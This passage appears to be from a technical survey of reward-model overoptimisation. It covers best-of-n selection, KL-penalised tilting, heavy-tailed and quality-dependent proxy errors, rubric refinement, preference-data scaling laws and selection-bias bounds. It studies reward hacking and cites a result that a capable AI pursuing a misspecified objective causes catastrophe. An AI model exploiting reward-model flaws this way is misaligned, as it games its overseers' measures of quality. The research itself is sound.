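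The comparison of tails also works for problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes best-of-$n$ by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. The selected answer tends to come from the group with the higher typical scores when $n$ is small, and from the group with the thicker upper tail when $n$ is large. A heavy-tailed proxy is therefore harmless if the correct answers supply the tail, but a histogram of proxy scores alone can't show whether they do. Independent error is a special case in which both groups have the same tail, with the correct answers shifted up by a constant. If that tail is heavy, the shift makes less difference as $n$ grows, and accuracy falls back to the base policy's.

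### How selective a developer can afford to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their results into a rule of thumb: selecting a smaller fraction than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward over all answers. The numbers are alarming. By their figures, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 supports selecting only about the top 49% of answers (the formula gives 48%), and one with a correlation of 0.99 supports about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

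The rule is easiest to understand when the gold reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Answers in the top 1% of quality then differ by at most 0.01. Errors of about that size affect the ranking as much as quality does, and heavy-tailed errors soon affect it more.

But this rule applies to thick-tailed error on a bounded goal and fails badly elsewhere. With Gaussian quality and error and a correlation of 0.89, the top 1% of answers are 2.4 standard deviations better than average, and further selection only helps. With exponential error, selecting beyond the limit is useless rather than harmful. Even with thick-tailed error, selection can go much further before it does harm if good answers are spread out. The power-law example in the table has a correlation of 0.76, so the rule would limit selection to the top 87%, yet quality kept improving until roughly the top 10%. The gap was larger in one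 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own cases, with power laws for both quantities and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/256, where selection became harmful only at about the top one in 4 million.

The overall correlation between proxy and true reward is an unreliable safety measure, because the same correlation is compatible with unlimited improvement in true quality and with none. Measuring the correlation more precisely doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

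### Why a bounded proxy reward is no protection

Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about best-of-n. In their Theorem 5.3, the proxy reward is sub-Weibull with parameter $\theta$ under the base policy, and the gain in average proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than

$$(\log n)^{1/\theta}$$

up to constants. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, unlike KL-regularised training. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues implies that best-of-n with a heavy-tailed error ends up with no gain in gold reward at all, which is catastrophic Goodhart by the usual definition.

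Both theorems are correct because they concern different quantities. Zhang and colleagues limit the proxy reward, and Kwa and colleagues describe the gold reward. The contrast with KL-regularised training is real. A policy with a tiny KL divergence can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, while best-of-n can make no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so at a fixed $n$ its proxy reward can't run away. But a ceiling on the proxy gain puts no floor under the gold gain. (Their guarantee for training with a Rényi penalty also concerns the proxy.)

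Suppose, for example, that quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the error follows a Weibull distribution with exponent ½, rescaled to the same standard deviation. Then $\theta$ is ½, so the theorem allows the proxy gain to grow like $(\log n)^2$.

| Number of samples | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain if the error were Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 13 | about 0.35 | 2.3 |
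| 1,000,000 | about 46 | about 0.17 | 3.4 |

The proxy reward satisfies the bound, and increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million still halves the benefit. The theorem doesn't cover power laws. With a tail of $x^{-3}$, the proxy gain grows much faster, like the cube root of $n$.

### Selection that does worse than chance

With real reward models, choosing the highest-scoring answer sometimes gives worse results than choosing at random, which none of these cases allow. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks with checkable answers. In most cases they found no sign of a problem among the top scores. On a Python programming task, however, three reward models did worse with every increase in $n$. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a lower success rate than choosing one at random, by 16.5 percentage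 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

Error that is independent of quality can remove all the benefit of selection, but it can't make selection worse than a random choice. On this task the errors must have favoured wrong programs. When errors can depend on quality in this way, selection can push gold reward below the base average, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls to minus infinity.

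## When errors depend on the quality of the answer

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality don't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on quality. They suggest that when a policy moves towards answers with high error, it may activate features in the reward model that are associated with bad answers. Gao and colleagues' guess about length would fit this explanation, since the longest answers would have the largest errors and the most padding.

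Kwa and colleagues infer by elimination that errors depend on the quality of the answer, but undetected heavy tails could also explain their results. They did not measure this dependence in any reward model. The programming task on which three reward models chose worse than chance is more direct evidence of it.

Treating errors as independent of answer quality was a deliberate simplification. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that earlier work had shown how optimising for one goal can damage another, so finding bad outcomes without that conflict seemed more interesting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for the conflict directly. It has a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and list serious flaws that only the high-scoring ones share, so that training can penalise them.

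### When more optimisation lowers quality

Let $\pi^*$ be the exponentially tilted policy. As the penalty weakens and $1/\beta$ rises, its average gold reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(U, V) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(X, V)$$

When errors are independent of answer quality, the last term is zero, so gold reward can't fall. It falls when errors are larger on worse answers by enough to outweigh the variance of $V$, a condition that doesn't involve tails.

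The covariance is taken over the current policy's answers, and it can change sign as the policy moves. A positive correlation between proxy and gold reward under the base policy therefore guarantees only that the first small step helps. (A chi-squared penalty can turn such a correlation into a proper guarantee.)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

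| Answer | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and average acceptability is 0.743. Gans points out that average acceptability ends at 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero, because the worst answer has the highest reward. According to the tilting formula, it first rises to a peak of 0.86 at a KL divergence of 0.6 nats, because the policy is mostly moving from the second answer to the first. It returns to its starting level by 1.1 nats and reaches 0.4 at 3.9 nats. The rewards that produce this familiar rise and fall all lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

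### Errors that are right on average

The light-tailed guarantee can fail if independence is weakened to the assumption that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote, in which quality $V$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between -1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers are scored without error.

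With a score threshold of 6, an answer outside the noisy band passes only if its quality is above 6, which happens about once in a billion answers. An answer of average quality passes if its error is at least three standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in 740. Almost all the answers selected are therefore mediocre ones with large positive errors.

Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, the base average. It should be 1, the top edge of the noisy band, because better answers within the band need smaller errors to pass. Their argument still holds, since quality can't exceed 1 here, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent and Gaussian.

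Moving the band makes the outcome much worse. Suppose only answers with quality between -2 and -1, which are 14% of all answers, have noisy scores. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is then 0.80.

| Score threshold | Share of answers kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | -0.97 |

Quality rises, peaks and then falls well below the base average of 0, toward a limit of -1. The errors are unbiased at every quality level and Gaussian wherever they occur.

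KL-penalised training goes the same way. Gans derives how tilting reweights each quality level, and in the notation used here the density of $V$ after tilting is proportional to

$$p(v)\, e^{v/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{X/\beta} \mid V = v\big]$$

where $p(v)$ is its density under the base policy. If errors at quality $v$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2(v)$, the last factor is $e^{\tau^2(v)/2\beta^2}$. Halving $\beta$ doubles the exponent that favours quality and quadruples the exponent that favours noise. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of quality multiplies an answer's weight by 7.4, while an error variance of 4 multiplies the average weight by about 3,000. A strongly optimised policy therefore drifts towards whatever quality level the reward model judges least reliably.

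### Jointly Gaussian quality and error

The noisy bands are artificial. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a smoother kind of dependence, in which $V$ and $X$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Let $a$ be the variance of $V$, $b$ the variance of $X$ and $c$ their covariance. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

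The fraction is the covariance of $U$ and $V$ divided by the variance of $U$, which is the slope of a regression of quality on score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a$ exceeds $b$, which makes $\sqrt{ab}$ less than $a$. A covariance can't exceed $\sqrt{ab}$ in absolute value, so the slope must be positive and quality grows without limit.

Without that assumption, the slope can be negative even when both tails are light. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the slope is $-0.5/2 = -0.25$, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers average quality by a quarter of a point. The top 1% of answers by score are 0.94 standard deviations worse than average. If the error had the same variance but were independent of quality, they would be 1.19 standard deviations better than average.

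According to the paper's abstract, dependence doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's law when goal and error are both light-tailed. This claim is too broad because the proof covers only joint Gaussians with $a > b$, not the case above or the noisy bands.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a negative covariance improves quality when $a > b$, which is true at a fixed score threshold. But a negative covariance also narrows the spread of scores, which makes the same threshold harder to reach. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, changing $c$ from 0 to $-0.25$ raises the slope from 0.8 to 1, but reduces the quality gain at a fixed share of answers kept by about 3%.

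Joint Gaussians can't explain the measured curves, because their slope is constant and optimisation therefore either helps at every score or hurts at every score. A developer would also notice a proxy with a negative slope before training began, since the one in the example above would rank only 38% of random pairs correctly. For true reward to rise and then fall, the relationship between error and quality has to change at higher scores, as it does in the three-answer example and the noisy bands.

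### Heavy tails and dependence together

With an independent heavy-tailed error, the worst that selection can do in the limit is return quality to the base average. Dependence removes that floor. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality is exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible answer has quality 0. The error is at least $\eta$, and worse answers tend to have larger errors:

$$\Pr(X > x \mid V = v) = \exp\!\Big(-v\big[(x/\eta)^{k} - 1\big]\Big)$$

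Averaging this over all answers gives a power-law tail, $(\eta/x)^k$. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for $k > 1$ the average quality of answers scoring above $m$ shrinks like $(\eta/m)^k$. Selecting for high scores pushes quality towards its minimum, because an answer with an enormous error is very probably terrible.

They note that, oddly, a larger $k$, meaning a lighter tail, makes the collapse faster. With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 100, average quality is about $10^{-4}$ for $k = 2$ and $10^{-6}$ for $k = 3$. But a lighter tail also leaves fewer answers above the threshold. At high thresholds, the share of answers kept and their average quality are both roughly $(\eta/m)^k$, whatever $k$ is. A developer who chooses how many samples to draw, rather than a score to exceed, would therefore eventually see the same collapse with either tail.

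El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the worst case in their Theorem 6. Quality $V$ is never above 0 and has no lower limit, with $-V$ exponential with mean 1. At every quality level the error has mean zero and the same variance. Only the exponent of its power-law tail varies, falling from 4 for the best answers towards 3 as answers get worse. As the threshold rises, expected quality goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors at each quality level would not detect the problem.

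Average quality falls very slowly, however. At high thresholds, an answer of quality $v$ has a weight of roughly $e^{v}\, m^{-1/(1-v)}$, ignoring less important factors, and this is largest near $v = 1 - \sqrt{\log m}$. Even at a threshold of a million standard deviations of the error, which fewer than one answer in $10^{18}$ would pass, average quality would be only around -3 or -4, compared with -1 for the base policy. The theorem proves that average quality can fall without limit, but it gives little reason to expect a very large drop in practice.

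The two papers define "strong Goodhart" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it to mean that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases in which the expected goal goes to its lowest possible value, and call an outcome weak if the goal merely stays below its maximum. The band between -2 and -1 would count as weak by the second definition, even though selection there ends up one standard deviation below the base policy.

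### Errors near the top matter most

If errors vary with quality, some parts of the quality scale should matter more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examine this in a model where dependence is total, in the sense that an answer's quality completely determines its proxy score. Gold reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and so is proxy reward, so the reward model only shuffles the ranking. If $g(u)$ is the gold reward of the answer with proxy score $u$, the tilted policy's average gold reward is

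$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

which is also its win rate against the base policy. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$ and not on the shuffling, so different mistakes can be compared at equal KL. The exponential weight makes mistakes at high proxy scores far more costly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also find that a proxy's influence on true reward grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

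Zhang, Wang and colleagues simulate reward models that reverse the order of either the best or the worst answers and rank the rest correctly. The table gives win rates calculated from their formula.

| Part of the ranking reversed | 0.6 nats | 2.3 nats | KL without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Worst half | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Best half | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| Best 10% | 79% | 93% | 90% |
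| Worst 90% | 48% | 91% | 100% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers makes almost no difference, while reversing the ranking of the best half produces overoptimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors on high-reward answers, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training.

The last two rows complicate this a little. When the reward model misorders only the best 10% of answers, the win rate falls from a peak of about 93% to 90%. The drop is small because every answer in that group is good. A reward model that is right only about the best 10% does worse than chance at 0.6 nats, and at 2.3 nats it is still slightly behind the model that is wrong only about the best 10%.

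The "high-reward region" here has to mean the answers the proxy ranks highest, because the weight in the formula depends on the proxy score. The quality of those answers therefore matters. In the simulations with a reversed top, they are at least fairly good. In Gans's example, the proxy ranks the worst available answer first, and ordering the two better answers correctly doesn't help. A reward model has to order excellent answers correctly and also avoid ranking bad answers among them.

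### Training on rubrics that separate excellent answers

It is hard to make a reward model accurate on the best answers, because a base policy rarely writes excellent answers for it to learn from. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their text may learn to recognise those models' style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

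Their method refines a rubric to break ties between strong answers. It scores a pool of answers from stronger models, asks GPT-4.1 for criteria that distinguish the top two, then repeats. In one medical case, two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric included a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

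They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. To vary the quality of the pairs used for refinement, they took "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from 16 frontier models for the diverse pool. The table shows results for medical prompts and how accurately the rubrics predicted GPT-4.1's preferences on 1,000 training prompts.

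| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on Qwen3-8B's answers | Accuracy on the base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

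Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean worse than guessing. On finance prompts, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the initial rubrics to 49.6% with four diverse pairs, and on a general set it rose from 31.3% to 39.7%.

The second and third rows are the best test of the theory. Using one great pair instead of one good pair made the rubrics more accurate on strong answers and less accurate on weak ones, and training results improved. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because diverse pairs gave better training results despite slightly lower accuracy on strong answers.

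In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the diverse rubrics also declined, but much later. These rewards are between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail can't be the cause. If the policies were close to the tilted optimum, independent errors can't be the cause either.

Conventional reward models did not benefit from strong answers in the same way. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs from the base policy led to a win rate of 26.8% on the medical prompts. Training it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers instead lowered the win rate to 22.4%. Using both sets raised it to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score didn't improve, which suggests that the policy had mostly learned to score well with the judge. The unrefined rubrics led to a win rate of 21.7%, lower than the ordinary reward model's, so the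 gain came from refining the rubrics, not merely from using them.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this to remove any mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's, but it means the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The HealthBench scores are a more independent check because they use criteria written by experts, and they rose by less.

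### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

The tilted policy is where training would end up if it optimised perfectly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at the route instead. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. When answers share no features, the logit of an answer $y$ (its unnormalised log-probability) grows at the rate

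$$\pi(y)\,\big(U(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big)$$

An answer that scores below the policy's average loses probability, and it usually doesn't matter exactly how far below its score is. This agrees with the finding that mistakes about poor answers do little harm. Mistakes about very rare answers also hardly matter, because of the factor $\pi(y)$, but this protection is temporary. The bound that Shang and colleagues prove requires the misjudged answers to have an initial probability that is exponentially smaller the longer training lasts.

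The same factor makes some errors useful. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of -1. The mediocre answer's logit grows about 90 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer -1, the policy can move directly to the best one. Conversely, giving a common bad answer a middling score can slow training even if the score is too low to change the final policy.

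Shang and colleagues used this to grade reward models. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a ranking mistake against a reward model if every answer that should have lost scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model for the gold score. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the policy was to produce the answers didn't consistently help. Knowing roughly where on the quality scale a reward model makes mistakes therefore still only weakly predicts how well a policy trained on it will turn out.

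## What a limited amount of preference data can support

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so a small set should support less optimisation than a large one. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* makes this quantitative. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats of KL divergence, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

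Spending more KL helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that only more data helps, and it helps very slowly.

The underlying problem is generalisation, here meaning the gap between how good a choice looks on the data and how good it is. Selecting for high scores favours overrated answers, and the overrating gets worse when the scores are based on less data.

### A limit from KL and a limit from data

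The theory replaces language with a simple selection problem. There is a large pool of responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$, whatever its reward. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy sees the results and picks an admissible response. For every such policy,

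$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the earlier square-root bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about any others, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best admissible response that appeared in a comparison, and on average at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are admissible.

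Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. For any $t > 0$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(V_i - \mu)}$ over the qualifying responses, so

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The left-hand side is at least $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$, by Jensen's inequality. Since the exponential on the right is at least 1, taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1 + 2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

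The argument doesn't use the labels, so even exact gold scores for all $2M$ responses would not change the limit. The limit comes from how many responses the data cover, not from annotator noise. If $p$ is 1, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

A policy can get close to this limit if annotators compare only a small set of responses. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses uses all $M$ comparisons and ranks the set completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked admissible response. Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when both budgets are large.

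The same holds in the limit when annotators make Bradley-Terry errors and the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. But the guarantee takes effect very slowly. Two excellent responses both beat nearly everything else, so their win shares are almost equal and a little noise can swap their ranks. When the noise scale equals $\sigma$, the proof's bound on the resulting loss drops below $0.1\sigma$ only once the set contains about $10^{39}$ responses. The real loss is surely much smaller than this bound, but the proof doesn't establish that.

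The practical advice is to set $K$ near $\log(pM)$, where $p$ stands for how well data about one prompt carry over to another. Best-of-n with $n = M$ uses about $\log M - 1$ nats, so for $p = 1$ this roughly means stopping when selection reaches answers as rare as the rarest in the dataset. However, $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure directly. With 100,000 comparisons, the recommended $K$ is 11.5 nats if $p$ is 1 and 4.6 nats if $p$ is 0.001.

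The paper also warns that a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but its theorem predicts a plateau. The proxy in the proof is the average gold reward given the data, so a response that never appeared in a comparison gets the score $\mu$. With that proxy, average proxy reward and average gold reward are equal for every policy, and a larger budget can't make the result worse. A real reward model doesn't default to $\mu$ on unfamiliar text. If its extrapolations have a heavy tail, a cap of $\log M$ nats doesn't protect against them, since a policy can gain a large proxy reward from rare answers while using only a few hundredths of a nat.

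In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar selection model to study how optimisation causes harm. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective causes catastrophic outcomes, even though random behaviour would be safe. Constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

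### How well the formula fits

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* follows the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them off, for 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. In each setting, they fitted the formula to ten proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

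They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any $n$. They also tried exponential tilting over the same sampled responses. For each candidate formula $f(M)$, they fitted the peak gain as $a + b f(M)$, with $a$ and $b$ free. The table gives the share of variance in peak gain that each formula explains in four of the ten settings.

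| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy settings, Bradley-Terry sampling flipped 33.6% of the labels. The gains still followed the same curve, a little less closely.

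The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. A paired test favours $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is so close to linear in $\log M$ (the squared correlation is about 0.998) that telling them apart would take a far wider range of dataset sizes.

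Larger datasets also had more prompts and gave the proxy more updates, because the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts and trained for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset contained two prompts and gave the proxy one update, while the largest gave it 500. Some of the curve may therefore describe how quickly fine-tuning turns a language model into a reward model. The researchers also used gold scores to pick the best $n$ for each proxy, so the fits test how the peak depends on $M$ but not whether $\log(pM)$ is a good KL budget. They name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

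The upper bound does not require Gaussian rewards. Both parts of its proof need only the inequality $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(V-\mu)}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for positive $t$, which many non-Gaussian rewards satisfy. This matters because the gold scores were skewed towards low values on four prompts that the researchers checked, with skewness between -0.75 and -0.22.

A heavy-tailed gold reward would break that inequality. The KL limit would disappear, because a policy could then raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence. The data limit would remain, but with a different exponent. The $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ rate that Zhang and colleagues proved for best-of-n applies to the maximum of any $n$ sub-Weibull quantities, so the best response in the data can exceed the average by an amount of order $(\log M)^{1/\theta}$, which is $(\log M)^2$ when $\theta = ½$.

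If only the error is heavy-tailed, the maximum achievable gold reward doesn't change, but a policy optimized for the proxy may fall far short of it. The gold reward it achieves then depends on how badly the preference data skew the choice of policy.

### Selection bias and mutual information

Statisticians studied this problem before RLHF. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who has weight measurements and the activity of 2,000 genes for 1,000 people. She reports the gene whose activity correlates best with weight change. The correlation will tend to be smaller in a repeat study, an effect known as the winner's curse, because chance helped make that gene's correlation the strongest in the first sample.

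Let $\phi_i$ be the estimate for candidate $i$, $\mu_i$ its true value and $W$ the candidate chosen after seeing the data. The selection bias is $\mathbb{E}[\phi_W - \mu_W]$. If the candidates are answers and the estimates are reward scores, this is the generalisation gap. Russo and Zou prove that if every estimation error is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_W - \mu_W]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, I}$$

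where $I$ is the mutual information between the estimates and the choice. It is the KL divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if the choice ignored the data, so it measures how strongly the data influence the choice.

An analyst who fixes the choice in advance has $I = 0$ and no bias. One who picks the highest of $m$ independent estimates with the same distribution has $I = \log m$, and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which is nearly exact when the estimates are Gaussian and $m$ is large. Picking at random from the top $m_0$ lowers $I$ to $\log(m/m_0)$. With 10,000 candidates, the bound is $4.3\sigma$ for the top one and $3.7\sigma$ for one picked at random from the top ten.

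Averaging helps more, shrinking the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ if each estimate is the mean of $k$ independent data points. Preference data allow little averaging, because a reward model's training set usually compares each response only once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that scored 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, any averaging has to come from the network treating similar responses alike, so there may be almost nothing to average for a response unlike the rest.

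### A small influence can cause a large bias

The bound has a comforting implication: if the data influence the choice only slightly, the choice can't be badly overrated. This fails under heavy tails for the selector of Zhang and colleagues, which picks the highest of $n$ independent values with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise a random one. The mutual information is

$$I = \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) + \frac{1 + (n-1)\varepsilon}{n}\log\big(1 + (n-1)\varepsilon\big)$$

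Values with tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the case $\theta = ½$, have mean 2. With about 22,000 candidates, $\log n$ is 10, so setting $\varepsilon = 1/\log n$ means picking the highest-valued candidate 10% of the time. The first term of the formula is then about -0.09 and the second about 0.77, so the information is roughly 0.7 nats.

Each value has the distribution of a squared exponential variable. The largest of 22,000 exponentials averages 10.6 with a variance of 1.6, so the largest value averages $10.6^2 + 1.6$, or about 114. The expected chosen value is therefore

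$$0.1 \times 114 + 0.9 \times 2 \approx 13$$

The table extends the calculation to more candidates, again with $\varepsilon = 1/\log n$. For comparison, the fourth column gives the highest average that Russo and Zou's bound would allow for Gaussian values with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Candidates | Mutual information | Average chosen value | Gaussian limit | Rényi information, order 2 |
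|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 0.68 nats | 13 | 7.2 | 5.4 nats |
| 490 million | 0.80 nats | 23 | 7.7 | 14 nats |
| $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.88 nats | 43 | 7.9 | 33 nats |

The mutual information never reaches 1 nat because making one candidate 2,200 times as likely, a tenth of the time, adds less than a nat. A KL penalty can fail for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure influence with Rényi mutual information of some order $\alpha > 1$. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio rather than the average of the logarithm, so rare but huge ratios count for much more, as the last column shows. Their replacement bound is

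$$\mathbb{E}|X_W| \;\le\; c\,\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,\big(I_\alpha + C\big)^{1/\theta} + 2\Big)$$

Here $c$ measures the size of the values, and $C$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. The bound grows as $I_\alpha^{1/\theta}$, which is a square root for Gaussian-like tails, as in the original bound, linear for exponential-like tails, and a square for $\theta = ½$. A selector that always picks the highest of $n$ independent values has $I_\alpha = \log n$ at every order, so the bound grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Maxima of Weibull values grow at the same rate, so the exponent can't be any smaller.

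However, the bound is numerically very loose. In the example with 22,000 candidates, $c$ is 4 and the smallest permitted $C$ at order 2 is about 9.1. These values give a bound of about 3,400, while the true value is 13. Choosing the best order only lowers the bound to about 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues test a more refined version of the bound on a two-dimensional example from Asadi and colleagues (2018). They draw two independent values with the $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ tail, treat them as the coordinates of a point, and give each direction on a circle the value of the point's projection onto it. The selector picks the best direction with probability $\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise. The bound above is infinite here because directions form a continuum and an exact direction can carry infinite information. The refined version divides the circle into finer and finer arcs and adds up the information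 carried by the choice of arc at each scale.

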